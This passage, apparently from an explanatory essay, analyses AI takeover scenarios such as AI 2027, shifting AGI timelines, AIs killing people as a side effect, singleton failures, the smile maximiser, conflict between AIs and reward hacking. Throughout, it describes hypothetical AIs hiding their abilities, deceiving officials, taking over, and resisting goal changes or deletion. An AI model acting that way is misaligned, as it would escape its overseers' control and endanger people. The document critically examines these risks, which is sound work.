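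The story is an illustration, and as Astral Codex Ten notes, the book warns that nobody can know how events would really go. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. That criticism is fair where the story relies on a dangerous AI hiding its abilities, because a model that fails a hard test might then be weak or might be pretending.

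In the real world, a mathematician at Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Sable would have kept quiet, so the announcement is evidence that Claude was not hiding this ability. We can't infer from it whether Claude has abilities it has never shown.

### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional American company whose AIs take over its research during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they keep racing.

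In the racing ending, the company and the government find signs that their best AI is misaligned but continue because they fear China. The AI gives excellent advice, wins officials' trust and takes on a growing role in the economy and the armed forces. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart at humanity's expense, and the two countries fill whole regions with robot factories. By mid-2030 the AI no longer needs people and kills them to make room for more solar panels and data centres. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* also summarises this ending.

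This AI doesn't have to hide as much as Sable, but it has to wait longer. It must be superhuman at AI research, politics and planning an industrial build-up over several years. It meets RAND's four requirements for extinction largely because people give it physical control and build the robots that let it operate without humans.

In both stories, the AI wins with help rather than as a single system acting alone. Sable runs as many copies and uses human laboratories, and the AI in *AI 2027* has two governments working for it. A superintelligence might be able to win alone, but it would have little reason to refuse useful help. These stories may therefore require lower abilities than the ones that define this level.

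The forecasters have changed their dates several times. In 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that they now expected AI to code by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His forecast was for the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

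The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Such an AI would be so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then employ the best human researchers in the world. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

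Their main reason was METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. From it, they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put this measure five months ahead of their 2025 story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Progress on other measures was slower than in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent.

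Forecasts that change this much in a year are a weak guide to when a takeover might happen. Part of the change comes from comparing forecasts of different milestones, but the November change also relies heavily on one report about one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The same post reports that Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and that he wants a pause.

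### Death as a side effect

An AI with a decisive advantage might kill people without hating them. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that kills people to use the matter in their bodies or the resources they depend on. It might turn living things into fuel and building material for tiny robots, cover the land with solar panels, or dismantle the Earth to build computers in space.

The weakest part of this argument is the idea that human bodies would be valuable as raw material. People contain only about a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things, and living things are a tiny part of the planet. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers supposed, because people could be useful to it in many ways.

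The planet is a more plausible target. Water, life and volcanoes have concentrated many elements on Earth that are hard to mine on asteroids. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the Earth has about half the mass of the other rocky planets combined. It actually has slightly more mass than Mercury, Venus and Mars put together, which strengthens their argument.

In another of their scenarios, the AI has no interest in people or the Earth and moves into space. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave the Earth in the dark. The exhaust from its starships might also expose the Earth to dangerous radiation. If people tried to destroy the collectors or build a second AI, it would probably sterilise the planet.

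Even a distant AI could harm people by leaving a guard behind to stop them from building AI or space weapons. Civilisation might go on much as before, but people would be unable to deflect an asteroid or use advanced AI to control engineered diseases. Diseases would probably be the more urgent danger, since asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit the Earth only about once every half a million years.

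The likelihood of these deaths depends on whether the AI values people at all. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared even very slightly about humanity could leave a gap in its collectors for that light and lose almost no energy. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest trying to persuade an AI that preserving humanity has a small positive value for it. An AI that gave people no value would have no reason to give up even that little energy. If it feared that people might build a rival, it could disarm them instead of killing them, but killing them might be simpler and more certain.

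### How much can intelligence do?

All these scenarios assume that great intelligence brings great power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts this in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals, but Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse.

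In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can prevent an AI from gaining power. They also expect the need for real-world experience to slow AI down. They doubt that AI could do much better than trained people using ordinary software at predicting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

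Some events are very hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster is. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An AI with measurements a thousand times as accurate could forecast about 20 days further ahead, because errors take about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more days. Politics may be even harder to predict, because people can change their plans when they hear a prediction.

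A takeover would not require perfect prediction. The chess engine Stockfish cannot foresee every move its opponent will make, but it wins by responding well to each one. A better reason to doubt that an AI could take over is that it may not start on equal terms, as both sides do in chess. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns against a full set, a competent amateur would beat it. An AI that began with no money, weapons or factories would also be severely handicapped, and nobody knows how much intelligence it would need to overcome that.

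The strongest evidence against the sceptics is the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and that two independent groups confirmed it within a day. Few people had expected it so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous open questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

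The results also bear on whether AI thinks better or only faster. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that its proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Speed and persistence might be enough for that. At first glance, he thought Claude's proof of the full hypothesis was very different. But Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, says he guided Claude to the right starting point and that it far outpaced him near the end.

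Yudkowsky considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign that people had identified in advance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes his view that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, AI could become superhuman at writing software, breaking into computers and designing chips. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that a model that can solve the hardest problems might struggle to plan a wedding.

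The results show that the best human experts are far from the limit of what is possible in at least one intellectual field, and that experts can badly misjudge how soon AI will pass them. The failure of today's models to reach a supposed ceiling on AI's abilities in other fields is therefore not a good enough argument that the ceiling exists.

They reveal much less about power in the physical world, because mathematicians can test ideas without physical experiments. A computer that needs a minute to check an idea can check about half a million in a year, one after another. A laboratory that needs a month for each experiment can do 12. An AI whose ideas were ten times as good would get as much from those 12 experiments as people get from 120, which is a large gain but still far short of half a million.

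Ordinary work also remains harder for AI than tests suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. The length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* had predicted. These figures concern work on computers, where AI is strongest, so they are a good reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over quickly to running a factory.

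The results of 2026 offer the most evidence that AI could develop two of Bostrom's six superpowers, hacking and intelligence amplification. They offer some evidence for technology research, which depends partly on mathematics, and little for strategising, social manipulation or economic productivity. No model has yet been better at any of the six than the rest of civilisation combined.

The physical limits matter much more for a takeover that depends on a new invention, such as self-copying microscopic machines, than for one that uses existing weapons, laboratories and institutions. Time can also make up for limited ability. Bostrom thinks that a patient and careful decision-maker with no opponents could eventually spread through much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. The AI in *AI 2027* gains its position over several years, while people build most of what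 it needs. The more control people hand over before an AI becomes superhuman, the less the physical limits will constrain it.

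## Failures of a superhuman AI that already runs the world

An AI that had taken or been given control of the world could still ruin it by mistake. In 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser. The rice harvest fell sharply, and within about seven months the government had dropped most of the ban and turned to imported rice. If one AI ran every farm on Earth and made the same mistake everywhere, no country could make up the loss with imports, and perhaps nobody could reverse the decision.

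A superhuman AI that ran the world would be a singleton, a term that Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, also applies to a democratic world republic, provided that nothing could threaten its supremacy. A singleton could end arms races, because it would have no rivals. But Bostrom warns that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many goes wrong, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run countries can serve as a model for reform. None of this would be possible under a singleton.

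Most of the faults that could bring down a world run by a superhuman AI, such as misread instructions and crashes, already occur in today's software. They become global catastrophes only if humanity depends on one AI or a few. An AI would normally have to be superhuman to gain that position and run the planet well enough to keep it, though people could also hand the position to a weaker AI.

### Good intentions, badly stated

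In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness the basic goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Turchin and Denkenberger call such an AI a smile maximiser. It would probably kill everyone, because printed smiles are easier to make than happy people.

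Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that seeing a difference is easy, but the training examples may not settle whether the difference matters. Suppose a picture has only three pixels, each black or white. There are eight possible pictures and 256 ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". If a teacher labels five of the pictures, eight ways of sorting still fit those labels. A real photograph has far more pixels, and an AI that can rebuild matter will encounter things nobody thought to label.

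Even an AI with a perfect idea of a human smile might fail. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was strong, it could fix their faces into permanent smiles. According to a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the early success would look like experimental proof that the method was sound. In 2004 Hibbard amended his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the AI's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

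Hibbard was right that capable machines would grasp the difference between a printed smile and a happy person. Current chatbots already do, so the smiley-face scenario now looks like a poor prediction. But Yudkowsky's underlying worry remains, because an AI can know what people want without having that as its goal. Developers still train models on substitutes such as human ratings and written principles, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that this only moves the problem into the choice of substitute.

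Turchin and Denkenberger list several other ways a well-meant goal could kill people. One is that an AI might take commands literally. If a transport minister asked an adviser to make sure that nobody ever died on the roads again, and the adviser suggested banning travel, the minister would dismiss the idea. An AI that ran the world could impose the ban, which would also stop food deliveries. Turchin and Denkenberger think legal codes are so long partly because it is hard to say exactly what one means.

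A tiny chance of something enormous could also dominate the AI's decisions. Suppose it calculates that killing all eight billion people now has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 10³⁰ deaths in the distant future. The expected saving is 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the present population, so an AI that only compared expected lives saved and lost would go ahead. An upper limit on the value of any outcome would prevent this, just as it would discourage a young AI from doomsday blackmail. If no outcome could count for more than 1,000 times the present population, a chance below one in 1,000 could never justify the killing. But the AI would then hardly care whether a disaster killed 10²⁰ people or 10³⁰.

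Yudkowsky once suggested that an AI should work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that the AI might settle on whatever values most cultures have shared, including a taste for war. It might, for example, infer human values from the most popular television series and build a world like *Game of Thrones*. A superhuman AI seems unlikely to make that mistake, since most viewers don't want to live there. A better objection is that different methods of extrapolation could give different answers, and somebody has to choose the method before knowing which answer it will give.

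Some errors would disempower people without killing them. An AI might confine people in comfort so that they never hurt themselves, or stimulate their brains until they wanted nothing else. Either outcome could still end in extinction if people stopped having children.

Later work pays more attention to such losses. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. On that view, an AI could run the world peacefully for ever and still waste most of that value. But a rare outcome isn't always hard to achieve if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because engineers crashed many aircraft along the way and a world with one ruler might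 allow only one attempt.

### War between AIs

If several AIs became powerful together, Turchin and Denkenberger expect them either to share the world or to fight until one AI or a small group controlled it. They might fight through hacking or economic pressure. If they used physical weapons, people could die as bystanders, much as a nuclear war between two countries could starve a third. Turchin and Denkenberger's table lists a cold war between two AIs in the row for the singleton, although a singleton by Bostrom's definition has no rival.

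An AI that didn't care about people could also hold them hostage by threatening to release a deadly virus unless a friendlier AI surrendered. The threat would work only because the friendlier AI cared about people, so its concern for them would put them in danger.

Two benevolent AIs might also fight each other. One might care only about humans, while the other cared about every living thing and regarded the first as a monster. Turchin and Denkenberger think people would probably be fine under either one alone. Or one AI might want to protect people's freedom to choose, while the other wanted to make people happy even without their consent. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such conflicts to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

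Many writers doubt that very intelligent AIs would fight, because war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100 units. Each would win a war half the time, and each would lose 20 units by fighting. War would then leave each with 50 − 20 = 30 units on average, so both would do better with an even split, which gives each 50.

The two AIs could also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to companies that can either sign contracts or combine, and thought merging might suit AIs much better. They could build a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals and hand everything over to it. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that people could live off their property in a world of robots, protected by the laws that the robots used among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that AIs that could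 merge would not need such laws, so peace between AIs might leave people with less protection.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* explains why rational AIs might still fight. They might have different information. If each AI in the example believed it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would seem worth 60 to each, and no division of 100 units gives both sides 60. They might also be unable to make binding promises. An AI that expected its rival to be twice as strong next month might attack today, because the rival could not guarantee that it would never use its new strength.

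AIs may have better remedies for these problems than governments do. Each AI could copy itself, and the copies could inspect each other and report back only the facts needed for a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agreements of this kind, in which a player reveals a secret only if the other has bound itself not to exploit it. The practical difficulty is proving that the copy is genuine. *AI 2027 response* adds that a model's values may be too entangled with the rest of it for anyone to extract them and transfer them to a successor. Two AIs might then prefer war to the risk of creating a shared successor that served neither.

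Honesty and binding promises would not prevent every war. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that can make fully credible commitments and have no secrets about their strength. Before they know each other's plans, one commits to taking no less than 50 per cent of a resource and the other to no less than 70 per cent. Both keep their commitments, so the bargaining fails. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a second procedure to use if their demands clash, but only if both thought of it in time.

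On balance, mature superintelligences seem less likely to fight than the AIs that come just before them. Clifton points out that AIs may learn to start destructive wars well before they learn to inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. If so, the danger of war is greatest near the level of young AI, which is a lower level than Turchin and Denkenberger's table suggests.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that making each AI loyal to its owners would not remove the danger either, since loyal AIs can still bargain badly on their owners' behalf. Threats are a particular concern, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the future could be worse than nothing if AIs or people carried out enough of them. One proposed defence is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it takes a threat to do something harmless,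 such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against people. A blackmailer could then threaten the harmless thing instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a leading AI company with two rivals only a month behind. According to a reader's comment on the story, the AIs agree to a treaty that limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another to 50 per cent. A new superintelligence called Consensus-1 rules the Earth and enforces the treaty. The treaty prevents a war but makes everyone depend on Consensus-1.

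### When the AI breaks down

If a singleton stopped, everything it ran would stop too. Turchin and Denkenberger give critical infrastructure, brain implants and protection against other AIs as examples. Some machines might carry on without supervision, which could be worse. Military drones, for example, might start a war that nobody had ordered.

Complexity makes faults hard to find. A system with only 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no one could test them all. A mistake by the first programmers might lie dormant for centuries. An AI that rewrites itself could add a new fault each time, or lose control of its surroundings while it restarts.

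Parts of the AI might also rebel. For example, the AI might build and test a successor, then decide to delete it, and the successor might resist. Distance would make a revolt harder to stop, because an order sent across the galaxy would take about 100,000 years to arrive, and by then the rebels could have built an empire.

Reward hacking is a fault in which an AI finds a way to raise its score without doing its task. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that altered its own rules, had trouble with a rule that tampered with its internal measure of value. An AI that ran the world and did this might neglect the world and let the power stations fail, or it might turn the planet into computer memory to store an ever larger score. If each time the AI rewrote its own code there were an independent 1 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one in 300 rewrites would be about 95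 per cent.

The AI might also stop for philosophical reasons. It might notice that no fact about the world proves that any goal is worth pursuing, conclude that its own goal is arbitrary, and do nothing. A chess program makes moves without a proof that winning matters, so this argument could stop only an AI whose design required it to justify its goal. Turchin and Denkenberger say that the risk is greatest for AIs that can change their goals. Infinite value is a harder problem. If the universe already contains infinite value, adding a finite amount leaves the total unchanged, so an AI that compared only totals would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Its designers could avoid this by having it compare the differences its actions make.

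### What Turing's halting problem proves

Turchin and Denkenberger support their worry with a result by Alan Turing. They write that nobody can predict when an algorithm will stop without running it, and conclude that neither an AI nor its creators can know whether the AI will halt. But Turing proved only that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt.

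His argument works by contradiction. Suppose a checker always predicted correctly whether a program would stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

It is still easy to tell whether many individual programs will stop. A program that counts down from ten and then ends will stop, and one that keeps printing the same word with no instruction to end will run for ever. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 2,328 programs from a competition for software that judges whether programs stop. With repeated attempts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, but they had more trouble with proofs.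 When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that could run for ever, it supplied a valid proof only about 41 per cent of the time. Performance also fell as programs grew longer.

An AI's designers can choose a program they understand. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes its calculation. They want AIs that are certain to halt, because nobody can check an answer if the AI never produces one. An AI in charge of a power grid should finish each decision and then begin another, indefinitely. Engineers can prove that a suitably simple design will finish each decision and always go on to the next.

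Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what a program does, so no universal test can determine whether an arbitrary AI will behave well. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But Melo and colleagues show that people can build particular AIs from parts with proven properties. The resulting guarantee depends on a correct definition of good behaviour, which the smile maximiser lacked.

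Turchin and Denkenberger's use of the halting problem therefore fails as a general argument. It gives no reason to expect a particular AI to stop, and Turing's proof does not cover a crash caused by a broken chip. They make a better, related point about self-improvement, which is that an AI may be unable to prove important facts about a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. This strengthens Salib's argument that an AI may see self-improvement as dangerous.

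### Would a superhuman AI repair itself?

Because of instrumental convergence, almost any AI would try to prevent its own breakdown. It could keep spare copies and a simple "safe mode" that ran essential services during repairs. If three systems each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year only about once in a billion years. A fault common to all three could make them fail together, but a superhuman AI could write the three programs differently to guard against this. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a halt at this late stage improbable.

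Intelligence helps much less with a badly stated goal than with a breakdown. A superhuman AI built to maximise smiles would not see that goal as a fault, and would use its intelligence to stop anyone from changing it. For such an AI, a wrong goal is therefore more dangerous than a breakdown.

A breakdown that is unlikely in any one year becomes likely if the AI rules for long enough. At a steady risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 1 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 10,000 years. The yearly risk might fall as the AI improved, but the harm from a breakdown would probably grow as people forgot how to run things themselves.

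Dividing control among many AIs would make a total breakdown less likely, but Turchin and Denkenberger warn that it would make war between the AIs more likely. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself. Some of these societies could keep their own farms, power stations and engineers, and practise living without the AI for a few weeks every year.
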